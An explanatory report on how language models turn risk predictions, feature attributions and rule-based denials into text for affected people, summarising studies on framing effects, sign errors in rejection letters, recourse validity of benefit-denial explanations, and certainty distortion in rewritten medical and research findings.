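Likelihood and uncertainty are separate parts of a verdict, and a renderer can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose two towns each have a predicted flood risk of 75 percent. In the first, k is 50, and nearly all the simulated values lie between about 60 and 85 percent. In the second, k is 950, and nearly all of them lie between about 72 and 78 percent. A renderer that behaves like the tested models might describe both floods as "likely" and both predictions as "somewhat certain".

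Suppose each council will pay for a barrier if the risk is above 70 percent. The second council can go ahead, since almost all of its range is above that limit. The first would have good reason to commission another survey, but it couldn't tell this from its report. Both reports give the correct likelihood, so they would pass a check on the main figure. But the first council doesn't learn how firm that figure is, which belongs to the reasons question. The study covers only the link from verdict to text, so it can't show how often a council would act differently.

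### The same odds as a gain or a loss

An exact number doesn't remove the influence of wording either, because it can be stated in two ways. A 60 percent chance of success is also a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how this choice of wording affects advice from seven language models. The models gave their own advice instead of putting an earlier verdict into words, so the study does not show how often a model distorts a verdict it is only asked to express.

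The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and work, and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gave a 60 percent chance that this would lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gave a 40 percent chance that it would not. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain, rate the risk, and briefly explain its advice. The researchers repeated this with 20, 40 and 80 percent chances of success.

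The answer differed between the two versions of the prompt in 32.4 percent of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In the most common change, the model answered "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. GPT-4o mini changed its answer in 63 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 percent, and Claude never switched between yes and no. Random variation explains only a little of this. In a smaller test with three models, repeating an identical prompt changed the answer 7 percent of the time, while changing the framing did so 34 percent of the time.

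The explanations also changed with the framing. Three people compared 140 pairs of responses without knowing which framing had produced each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the loss versions as making the action sound riskier (3.51, against 3.24 for the gain versions) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23).

The study does apply to rendered text when a language model reads it next. A patient might paste a hospital letter into a chatbot and ask whether to go ahead with a treatment. If the letter gives only the chance that the treatment will fail, the chatbot may advise against a treatment it would otherwise have been undecided about. Checking only for switches between yes and no would have missed 98 percent of the changes that Zhang and colleagues found.

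Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level that repetition alone produces. Telling the model to ignore the framing reduced them only to 22.8 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise writers to consider reporting both probabilities to human readers, who tend to react more negatively to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving.

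## Credit, job and school rejections explained from feature scores

The lender in the car-loan example had four written rules, so its reasons for a rejection were the rules the applicant failed. Other lenders use a statistical model that combines many inputs into one probability, and they reject anyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. That probability shows how risky an applicant looked but not why. Because the model doesn't produce a list of failed rules, separate software has to estimate afterwards how much each input mattered. A renderer can then turn those estimates into a letter.

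### How an input gets its score

The most common method of feature attribution is SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It compares the model's predictions with and without each input. To leave an input out, the software fills in values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions.

In an invented example, a lender uses a model with three inputs and rejects anyone whose predicted risk is 40 percent or more. One applicant wants a 48-month loan, has 200 dollars in savings and has been in her job for six years.

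| Inputs taken from her application | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Loan length | 40% |
| Savings | 26% |
| Time in job | 14% |
| Loan length and savings | 58% |
| Loan length and time in job | 34% |
| Savings and time in job | 20% |
| All three | 52% |

The effect of an input can depend on which inputs the software has already added. Loan length raises the risk by 20 points if it is added before savings and by 32 points if it is added after, because low savings matter more on a long loan. SHAP averages over all possible orders. Loan length comes before savings in half of them, so its score is +26. Savings adds 6 or 18 points, depending on the order, and gets +12. Time in the job always lowers the risk by 6 points and gets −6. The three scores add up to 32, the difference between her 52 percent and the average applicant's 20 percent.

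A correct letter would give the loan length as the main reason and her savings as the second, and would mention her six years in the job as a point in her favour. Saying that her time in the job had counted against her would be a *sign error*. She can't work out from the scores alone how short a loan she would need to ask for, so they don't give her recourse.

### From scores to a letter

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a November 2026 study from the University of Antwerp, tested five language models on this task. It used four public datasets and attached a decision to each prediction, so the rejections were hypothetical.

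| People in the data | Prediction | Decision | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants, 1970s | bad credit risk | no loan | 25% |
| Saudi private-sector employees | leaving the company | no promotion | 40% |
| Portuguese secondary-school students | failing the final year | compulsory remedial classes | 10% |
| Law students | failing the bar exam | no place at law school | 50% |

They took 100 rejected people from each dataset, and each letter came about in the same way:

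1. A random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees, predicted the risk. It did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health.
2. SHAP scored every input, and the software kept the three with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
3. The prompt gave the language model the person's data, figures for accepted people, the predicted risk, the threshold and the three scores. It also explained what a positive and a negative score meant.
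4. The language model wrote to the person in at most 250 words. It had to state the risk, explain which way each of the three inputs had counted, and suggest what to do next.

The researchers used three kinds of prompt. One included the person's protected attributes, another left them out, and the third changed one of them, for instance by presenting a girl as a boy. In all three, they told the model that the prediction had not used these attributes. A separate language model then extracted the claims from each letter so that software could compare them with the record. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. No applicant read the letters, so the study covers only how the model put verdicts into words.

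### Right probability, wrong reasons

The models almost always got the number behind the rejection right. Four of them stated it correctly in every letter, and the fifth, Ministral 14B, slipped only on the Saudi data, where 90.5 percent of its letters had the right figure. They did much worse on the reasons. These are the percentages correct when the prompt included the protected attributes:

| Model | Values of inputs | Direction of reasons | Order of importance |
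|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

With three reasons in each letter, this comes to about 4 sign errors per 100 letters for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 86 for GPT-4o mini.

In 86 percent of the errors, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B, did this with between 51 and 59 percent of favourable inputs, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

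Some inputs that sound bad count in an applicant's favour. In the German data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, and so did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time. Llama 4 Scout made a similar mistake when it replaced a false date for a battle with the historical one. In both cases, the model wrote a more plausible claim instead of the one in the prompt.

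In the clearest example, from the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 letters, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment". An employee who believed the letter might wait a few years before asking for a promotion again, although their short experience had helped.

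This reversal affected women more than men, because 53 percent of the women had one to five years of experience and only 26 percent of the men did. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input in 37 percent of women's letters and 70 percent of men's. Younger employees were similarly disadvantaged. When the researchers presented younger employees as older without changing anything else, the model was right about as often as before (32 percent, compared with 34), so its errors depended on years of experience, not age.

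In other cases, the three scores did not explain the rejection. A predicted risk of just 10 percent was enough to send a student to remedial classes, and 100 of the 130 students in the test data reached it. For a third of the students in the study, all three of the main inputs pointed towards passing. An accurate letter would have said so and explained how low the threshold was. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B sometimes described the favourable inputs as risks instead. One letter read, "Your record shows you've faced challenges in the past", though the students who received such letters had never failed a class. The prompt was partly to blame, because the model was asked which inputs drove the prediction and given three that could not explain the rejection.

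GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It wrote that some Saudi employees with job offers from other companies "have had limited external offers", and that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". It had replaced their real answer with the most common one among accepted employees. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it didn't. Removing sensitive data can therefore make a weak model less accurate.

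Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between social groups, mainly because they made so few errors. The researchers worry that only richer institutions will be able to afford accurate letters. But price seems a minor obstacle, since at the rates they list, a letter from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost less than one US cent, even with a 3,000-token prompt. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, since a bank can run one on its own computers without sending applicants' data to another company. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer small models may do better.

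An accurate letter can still mislead. This study's letter about the 5,096-mark loan, which advised asking for a term closer to 18 months, scored 100 percent on values, direction and order because none of those measures covers the advice.

### An audit of one credit letter

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found the same kind of error in a credit-scoring system they built. They used phi-2, an old model with only 2.7 billion parameters, and audited a single case. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of 92,000 dollars had asked to borrow that amount for a business venture, and the system estimated a 94 percent risk of default.

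The researchers could check four of the letter's claims against the scores, and three got the direction wrong. The letter gave the applicant's age, income and business purpose as reasons for the high risk, but all three had lowered it, and age was not among the main inputs supplied in the prompt. The letter correctly said that renting had raised the risk, but it omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score, nearly three times that of renting. As Pratama and Tseng acknowledge, one case can't show how often this happens. Phi-2 is also a poor guide to current models.

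They suggest that phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the scores. That fits the business venture, which sounds risky, but not income, since people usually expect a good income to lower risk. A simpler explanation for all three errors is that the model was justifying a high-risk verdict and treated whatever it mentioned as a cause of the risk.

The audit also shows that problems can arise before the renderer starts. Among the 100 applicants examined, the four largest scores made up an average of 72 percent of the total size of all scores, so a prompt limited to four inputs leaves out more than a quarter of the explanation. A past default hardly affected the scores because the lender's own credit grade already took it into account. A letter based on those scores could describe the model accurately without mentioning the default, but the applicant would not learn that an old default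 had hurt them through the grade.

### Positive words in rejection letters

The Antwerp researchers measured tone separately from accuracy. They counted the words in each letter that appear on a published list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative English words, and calculated

net sentiment = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

A letter with seven positive words and three negative ones scores 0.4. Letters from all five models had positive scores on average, from 0.29 for Ministral 14B to 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though every letter announced a rejection.

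A word count can't establish that the models softened the bad news, because the list was made for product reviews and some of its words belong to the subject of the letters. "Risk" counts as negative and appeared 2.4 times in the average German credit letter, while "commitment" and "stability" count as positive and are common in letters about jobs. As a result, the Saudi letters averaged 0.49 and the German ones 0.16, although the Saudi employees had the higher predicted risk. Counting single words also ignores negation, so "no risk" adds to the negative count.

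Accurate letters may be more positive because correctly reporting an applicant's strengths takes positive words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had the highest sentiment scores and also made the fewest sign errors. The study did not compare each letter with a plain baseline for the same decision, so its scores don't show how much warmth the renderer added.

Comparisons within one dataset are more reliable, because the letters being compared share the vocabulary of their subject. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about remedial classes (0.37 against 0.44). When the researchers presented the girls as boys, their average fell to 0.36, so the model was responding to the student's sex. But the effect is small. In a letter with 25 listed words, that fall means 17 positive words instead of 18, which a student might well not notice.

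### Disclaimers that take up space

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a caveat to its law school letters, such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision". When the prompt included race, 38 percent of non-white applicants received such a caveat, including 60 percent of Hispanic applicants, compared with 12 percent of white applicants. When the researchers presented the same non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10 percent, so the model was adding the caveat because of race.

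The disclaimer is accurate in that the random forest never received race or gender, although other inputs may be related to them. But it takes up part of a 250-word letter. All of Claude Sonnet 4.6's law school letters covered the three main inputs, but those with a disclaimer mentioned the other three inputs less often, about 32 times per 100 letters compared with about 71 in letters without one. Letters to the same non-white applicants contained about 44 such mentions per 100 letters when the prompt gave their race and 84 when it did not.

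The lost detail is secondary, and the researchers found the loss in only one model on one dataset. They also didn't test the sentence on readers, so they couldn't tell whether applicants would find it reassuring or wonder why it was there.

GPT-4o mini mentioned protected attributes in a more harmful way. It brought up health in 28 percent of letters to students in poor health and in 2 percent of letters to other students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as a factor in the outcome, although the prompt had ruled that out. A parent reading such a letter could reasonably conclude that the school had penalised a child for being ill.

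### Do persuasive explanations change decisions?

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect the people who read them. They recruited 320 people online and asked each to make 20 judgments about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw only that. The others also read an explanation by GPT-4o, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

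GPT-4o made the predictions itself rather than only putting them into words. But the researchers used only cases in which it had made the same prediction under all three prompts, so the groups differed only in the wording. The prediction without an explanation was the baseline.

The researchers expected more persuasive texts to make people follow the AI more often and judge less accurately. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral version. The extremely persuasive texts had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off.

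Following GPT-4o's predictions more often did not make readers more accurate, even though the predictions were right roughly 70 percent of the time. An unplanned analysis suggests that this was because explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Readers had been fairly good at spotting bad predictions without explanations, and fluent explanations seem to have made them worse at it.

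These readers judged other people's cases, so they were more like loan officers or teachers than rejected applicants. They also got feedback after every answer, whereas an applicant usually gets one letter and can't check it. Applicants may therefore be easier to mislead, though the experiment can't confirm this. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work by David Martens, one of the Antwerp researchers, in which general readers found narratives more convincing than SHAP scores alone in 93 percent of cases. A letter with a sign error may likewise be more convincing than the correct scores behind it.

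### What the law requires of the letter

The CFPB's rules on denial letters are part of Regulation B, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the duty to give accurate reasons as current law in 2026. A sign error in one of the principal reasons would make that reason false. But Regulation B covers only credit, so it would not apply to a denied promotion or a law school rejection.

Checking whether the reasons are accurate is also difficult. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations describes a model better. A lender's explanation could therefore pass one test and fail another even before a renderer puts it into words.

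The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, education and employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention tone, or whether different groups should get equally good explanations. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. A letter that reversed the reasons would make that difficult.

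It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not on the list of postponed provisions, so on its wording it already applies. However, a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender that kept an old system unchanged might never have to provide an explanation under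 Article 86.

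## Benefit and access denials with true but insufficient reasons

A denial letter can give a true reason that did count against the applicant and still lead them to a second denial. In the US public-housing example from Arunkumar, a family has assets above the legal limit and also owns a home, and either fact alone bars it. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, received the rules and the application and wrote that the family's assets "exceed the permitted limit of $100,000". It cited the correct regulation but did not mention the home. The family could spend months getting its assets under the limit, apply again and be denied because of the home.

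The second obstacle might have been easier to remove. Under the US federal regulation *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* (eCFR), a home doesn't count against a family that is offering it for sale or can show that it is too small, unsafe or too far from work. A family that knew about this rule could have contacted an estate agent about selling the home that same week.

Public agencies are starting to use language models for this kind of writing. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are introducing chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public Policy Lab with States of New Mexico and Oregon* describes a project to generate notices for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP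 recipients make sense of notices*, an early prototype restates a notice about a missed interview, with instructions to phone and reschedule and the sentence "This is the only thing you need to do". That may be true of the notice, but someone who rebooks the interview can still fail the income test. The prompt specified a short answer that would not overwhelm the reader, and Propel lists the loss of important information as a risk.

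### Recourse validity

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, asked whether a decision system offers people recourse. Arunkumar asks the same of a text. An explanation has *recourse validity* if changing the facts it cites as reasons, and nothing else, could turn the denial into an approval. In symbols:

RV(e) = 1 if some application y has D(y) = allow and matches x on every fact outside Δ; otherwise RV(e) = 0

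Here e is the explanation, x is the application as the person submitted it, and D is the set of rules. Δ contains the facts that e cites as reasons, except those that define what the person asked for. The type of aid stays fixed, for example, because a student who can't get a Pell grant might qualify for another kind of aid, but that would be a different request.

For the family's letter, Δ contains only the assets. Every application that differs from theirs only in assets still includes the home, so RV is 0. A letter that named both facts would score 1, because an application with lower assets and no home would pass.

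### One fact from every reason

In this framework, a *reason* is a set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are, but would not if any fact were removed from the set. The family's case has two reasons, each with one fact. An explanation gives recourse if and only if it includes at least one fact from every reason.

The housing letter is insufficient because it leaves out one of the reasons for denial, the home. The family could change its assets to any amount and still be denied, because the home alone is enough for a denial. If the letter named both facts, some change to them would have to lead to an approval, because any other facts that forced a denial would form a third reason, and there are only two.

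The argument is the same for three reasons, but a reason can also consist of several facts. Suppose that an invented food programme rejects a student for these reasons:

1. Her income is above the limit.
2. She studies at least half-time and has no student exemption. Neither fact would matter without the other.
3. She has not registered for work.

| Facts in the letter | Reasons it touches | Could she get an approval? |
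|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | No |
| Income, half-time study, no exemption | 1 and 2 | No |
| Income, half-time study, no work registration | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |

The last two letters each name three facts. The first letter describes the second reason completely, but even if she resolves that reason, she will still not have registered for work. The second letter never mentions the exemption, but she could earn less, take fewer courses and register for work, and then none of the three reasons would apply.

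A *hitting set* is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the smallest changes that would alter a model's prediction are the minimal hitting sets of the reasons for it, and that the reasons are the minimal hitting sets of those changes. They built on 1980s work on diagnosing faults. Arunkumar adds the condition that the request itself stays fixed and claims no new theory.

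One reason is enough if it shares a fact with each of the others. For example, every reason for refusing a programmer access to some code might depend on her role in the project. A letter that gives any one reason in full will then mention her role, and a new role could remove every reason. Sometimes the only shared fact is part of the request. In one set of rules for running software on servers, every violation depends on the request being for a new program rather than an update. Requesting an update would avoid every violation, but it wouldn't get the new program running.

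### Seven rule systems

Because the argument depends only on the rules, Arunkumar could work out, before any model wrote anything, how often a single reason would fail. The study covers simplified versions of three sets of US benefit rules and four sets of computer-access rules. Each version has between 5 and 10 facts, each with a few possible values, so software could check every combination.

| Rules | Denials | Denials with two or more reasons | Share of those in which no single reason is enough |
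|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% |
| Federal student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% |
| Document sharing | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Code hosting | 336 | 16 | 0% |
| Approved software sources | 448 | 192 | 100% |
| Programs with special privileges | 276 | 56 | 100% |

Code hosting is the exception because its reasons all involve the person's role. In the benefit rules, any one disqualifying condition is enough to bar an applicant, so an applicant who meets several has several mostly unrelated reasons for denial.

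### How often models left the person denied

Arunkumar then drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with only one, for a total of 420. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of these denials under various prompts. Eleven were open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, four were open models with 27 to 32 billion, and five were commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard prompt contained the request, the decision, the rules and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. The models therefore had to work out which rules applied, which is harder than putting a supplied list of reasons into words.

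Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and software checked them against the rules. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the software on 95 percent of them. In most of the disagreements, the software had passed an explanation that Arunkumar failed, so the published success rates may be slightly too high. Applicants did not read the explanations, so these results cover only the step from verdict to explanation.

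For denials with several reasons, 17,859 explanations stated at least one reason completely. In 37 percent of these, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been denied. That average depends heavily on which models were included, and more than half were small. The rate was 79 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 1 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Across all explanations of these denials, the commercial models gave recourse 92 to 99 percent of the time, the larger open models 44 to 97 percent, and the small ones 23 to 70 percent. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 97 percent, so an agency can keep applicants' data on its own computers without accepting a high failure rate. But when the prompt left out the rules and contained only the request and the decision, Gemma's score fell to 58 percent overall and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing.

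The number of reasons also made a large difference. These are the average percentages of explanations that gave recourse:

| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Four open models with reasoning on | Commercial models | Fewest facts to change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59 | 97 | 99 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33 | 92 | 98 | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 76 | 84 | 4.5 |

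Letting the four open models reason through the problem before answering raised their overall scores from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent, but it did not solve the hardest cases. On denials with four or more reasons, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored 76 percent at their usual settings, and 93, 88 and 78 percent, respectively, at high reasoning effort. Only 34 denials had that many reasons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

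The small models' explanations included too few facts and spread them poorly across the reasons. Choosing the same number of facts at random from the true reasons would have given recourse more often than any of the eleven small models did, by as much as 26 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. This is probably because a random choice draws facts from different reasons, whereas a model tends to finish describing one reason before it starts on another, as in the second letter to the student.

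Different models also tend to choose the same reason. In a separate test, Arunkumar used an invented set of rules for a program that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents, and told the models that the order of the rules did not matter. When two of the five open models each gave a single reason, they chose the same one 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 37 to 48 percent by chance. They most often chose a striking reason, an attempt to send data to an unknown domain. An applicant who asked a second chatbot to explain a denial might therefore get the same incomplete answer and take it as confirmation.

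### Does the audit log explain the failures?

Readers of an audit log want to know which rule justified a denial, so an entry can cite one rule and leave out advice. A limit of four sentences also makes it hard to cover five reasons. Arunkumar therefore asked 13 of the models to write to the person who had made the request, at any length. Nine of the eleven small models gave recourse more often, and the average gain was 14 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna were already above 90 percent and hardly changed.

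Most of the gain came from the extra length. Arunkumar tested this on three small models by asking for a text to the applicant but keeping the limit of two to four sentences:

| Model | Audit log, 2–4 sentences | Applicant, 2–4 sentences | Applicant, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 40% | 36% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23% | 27% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 28% | 53% |

The objection is partly right because the sentence limit caused some of the failures. But organisations also set such limits on messages to applicants. The university admissions program asked for one friendly sentence, and the prompt for the credit and job letters allowed 250 words. Even without a limit, these three models left the person without recourse in 41 to 63 percent of cases, and almost all the small models did better when the prompt asked for every rule.

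Some omissions are also justified. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) notes that a list of everything a model considers would overwhelm the reader, and that companies want to keep their models secret. In computer security, a complete list of reasons could help an intruder probe the rules. These concerns matter less for benefits, because the rules are public and an applicant who hears only one reason can lose months of support. Official guidance on US credit denials suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the hardest cases in the study needed 4.5 changes on average, so an applicant who fixed all four problems listed in a notice could still be denied.

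### Imagined applicants and real ones

Arunkumar drew the 420 denials evenly from all possible combinations of facts, not from real applicants. A rare ground for denial, such as a conviction for making methamphetamine in federally assisted housing, is therefore far more common in the test than among people who apply. Applicants with four grounds for denial are probably overrepresented too. The 96 percent of public-housing denials with several reasons reflects how the test cases were drawn, and the 37 percent failure rate doesn't estimate how many real families would get a useless letter. Estimating that would require an agency's own records.

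Credit data give a rough idea of how common the problem is among real people. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained three kinds of statistical model on each of three public lending datasets. Depending on the model and dataset, between 7 and 37 percent of the people the model rejected could get an approval only by changing two or more facts at once, and between 0.2 and 53 percent could not get one at all. Benefit programmes apply separate rules, so their shares could be quite different.

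Cheon and colleagues also tested the lists of reasons. Many lenders choose the reasons with SHAP or a similar method, so the researchers did the same and listed the four inputs with the largest scores. For one type of model trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77 percent of the lists contained no input that could reverse the decision if changed alone. Some of those applicants could have succeeded by changing two of the listed inputs together, but they couldn't have learned that from the list.

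Facts that applicants cannot change, such as citizenship, were enough on their own for a denial in 45 percent of the SNAP denials with several reasons, 70 percent of those for student aid and 86 percent of those for housing. An explanation that names citizenship still counts toward recourse validity, as though the applicant could change it. A stricter version of the measure holds such facts fixed and excludes denials that no other change could reverse. On that version, the commercial models averaged 96 percent for student aid and 98 percent for housing, and the small models averaged 26 and 36 percent, but only 13 student-aid denials and 7 housing denials remained. It would be most useful to tell the applicants in the excluded cases that no change will help. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models did so.

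### From the right facts to working advice

Recourse validity is also a lenient test because an explanation can pass if it includes the right facts but not what to do about them. Cheon and colleagues found a case where a model would approve an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 only if that income fell by at least $581. A letter that gave "income" as the reason would pass the test, but almost anyone reading it would try to earn more.

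Arunkumar therefore also tested the advice as written. A language model picked out each specific change that a text proposed, and software applied exactly those changes to the application. When the prompt required three small models to say what the person should change, 25 to 34 percent of their texts had recourse validity, but only 17 to 21 percent contained advice that worked. Among these texts, the advice worked in 59 to 64 percent of those with recourse validity and in at most 2 percent of those without it, so the recourse test identified bad advice much more reliably than good advice.

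The gap was larger for the texts addressed to the applicant. Across the 13 models, 37 to 95 percent of these texts had recourse validity, and 8 to 56 percent gave advice that worked. Part of the gap probably comes from the prompt, which asked why the request had failed and not what to do next. Nobody checked by hand whether the language model had identified the proposed changes correctly, so the figures for advice that worked are less certain than those for recourse validity.

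Advice that works in software can still fail in practice, because changing one fact often changes another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that knowing which facts would lead to an approval doesn't tell a person how to bring them about. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income, which resets their length of employment. The woman with the car loan could make the same mistake if her letter mentioned only her debt payments. The family with the house has a similar problem, because the money from a sale would probably count towards its asset limit.

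There is little evidence on what people do after reading an incomplete explanation. Arunkumar used six language models as stand-ins for readers and asked them which facts they would change. When the text gave only one correct reason, the models chose only facts from that reason in 73 percent of answers. Their choices covered every reason in 1 to 4 percent of trials, compared with 11 to 96 percent when the text gave all the reasons. Unlike these models, real applicants can ask someone at the agency. Propel reports that about half of the SNAP recipients it surveyed phone the agency when they have a question, and a caseworker might tell them about the second reason. Arunkumar also cites a 2025 user study by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in which plain lists of reasons helped people reverse a denial as often as descriptions of the required change did. However, each denial in that study had only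 one reason.

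## Hedged findings rewritten with more or less certainty

A benefit denial has no degrees of certainty, because the rules either allow an application or they don't. Other findings reach the language model with their certainty already in words, as when a radiologist writes that a shadow is "possibly" pneumonia. The model only has to preserve that certainty, not translate a number into words. But the certainty often depends on one short word, and a sentence can lose that word and still look correct.

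### From a possible cause to a definite one

One chest X-ray report described more empty space than usual behind the patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that makes it hard to breathe out, as one of several possible explanations. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrase the sentence. The paraphrase attributed the empty space to COPD without expressing any doubt.

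A clinician who read the original would probably order a breathing test, the usual way to confirm COPD, and keep other explanations in mind. After reading the paraphrase, they might prescribe inhalers and stop looking for other causes. A doctor with the original report open could notice the change, but a patient or specialist who received only the new version could not. The paraphrase would pass a check that it names the right observation and the right disease, but it would fail a check of whether the observation supports the diagnosis as firmly as stated.

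### How often the strength changes

*Certainty distortion* is a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain, and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. There is no direct way to measure c in a text, so Belem and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each pair and pick the more confident text, without telling it which was the original. It could rate the difference as clear, slight or absent. They then repeated each comparison with the texts in reverse order and counted contradictory answers as no difference.

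They tested five models on 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They had picked half of the X-ray sentences because they contained hedges. Each model paraphrased both kinds of sentence. It also rewrote the research findings as a New York Times journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in simple language for a patient. These are the percentages of rewrites in which the certainty changed:

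| Model | Research, paraphrase | Research, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

News style had the highest rate for every model. In one paper, the studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. The rates for simple language may be lower partly because the prompt included an instruction to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction.

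The rates include slight changes. When the researchers counted only clear ones, the rates for news style fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent. Rates were also lower when the models rewrote whole documents. The certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the claims in research abstracts and in only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in X-ray reports. However, the researchers had not checked the judge against human raters for these longer texts. The 75 percent rate for news style is therefore a poor guide to how many readers a rewrite would mislead.

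### Stronger more often than weaker

Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. On research findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them. Llama was the only one of the five models to weaken them more often than it strengthened them.

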